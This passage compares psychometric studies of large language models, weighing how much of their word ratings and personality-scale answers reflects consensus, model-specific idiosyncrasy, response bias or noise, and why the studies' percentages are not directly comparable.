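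In the real data, consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for an average of 16.9%, with general leanings and noise making up the rest. Idiosyncrasy was lowest for how positive or negative a word is (4.8%) and highest for its association with men or women (34.0%). To check that the method does not find idiosyncrasy where there is none, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without it 100 times for each scale. In these simulations, the estimate of idiosyncrasy never exceeded 0.033% of the variance.

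Idiosyncrasy could still include a response style. If one model uses the full range of a scale and another stays near the middle, they will differ from the consensus in opposite directions even if they rank the words identically. The formula has no separate term for this difference in scale use, and the simulations did not include it.

A further test suggests that differences in how much of the response range models use are unlikely to explain the whole result. The researchers tried to predict each model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from those on the other 13, and a model's own idiosyncrasies predicted them 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as another model's did. If models differed only in how much of the range they used, their idiosyncrasies would all follow the same consensus, and another model's should have predicted them about as well.

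The general leaning may also partly reflect content. A model that rates every word as related to morality may habitually give high numbers, or it may have a broad idea of morality. Distinguishing between these explanations would require ratings in both directions. Kriegmair and Wulff had such ratings only for positivity, where they asked separately how positive and how negative each word was and subtracted one rating from the other.

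### Do the findings conflict?

The percentages in these studies are shares of different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| Study | Models | What the variance describes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 56, mostly open-weight, with open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters | Differences between models on personality scales, divided into trait and bias | 81% to 90% bias |
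| Kriegmair and Wulff | 10 open-weight, 14 to 235 billion parameters | Single ratings of words, including consensus and noise | 16.9% idiosyncrasy |
| *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* | 50, both proprietary and open-weight | Differences between models in 45 questionnaire scores | 47.1% in one component |

Bias can dominate personality scores even if models have many views of their own, because averaging over items mostly cancels unrelated views but leaves the bias. Suppose that, across models, these views have a standard deviation of 1 on each item and bias has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a single answer, the views have four times the variance of the bias. In the average of 60 items, the variance of unrelated views falls to 1/60, while the variance of the bias stays at 0.25, which is 15 times as large.

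A trait is a particular pattern of idiosyncrasies, in which a model gives higher answers than other models to all the forward-keyed items and lower answers to all the reverse-keyed ones. Meyer and colleagues found that models differ little in the patterns that define human personality traits, while Kriegmair and Wulff found that models differ in other ways when they rate words. These findings are compatible, although the studies' samples differ in size and type of model. It is not yet known whether the differences in word ratings predict anything about how a model behaves, so they are not yet evidence of personality or values.

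The shared component could contain both bias and a pattern of this kind. A crossed analysis of the 45 questionnaires would help separate them, but it would need repeated answers, and in the existing data each model answered almost every item only once under each prompt. For the three items that appeared twice with identical prompts, the two answers matched 70.5% of the time, so a single unusual answer could easily be noise.
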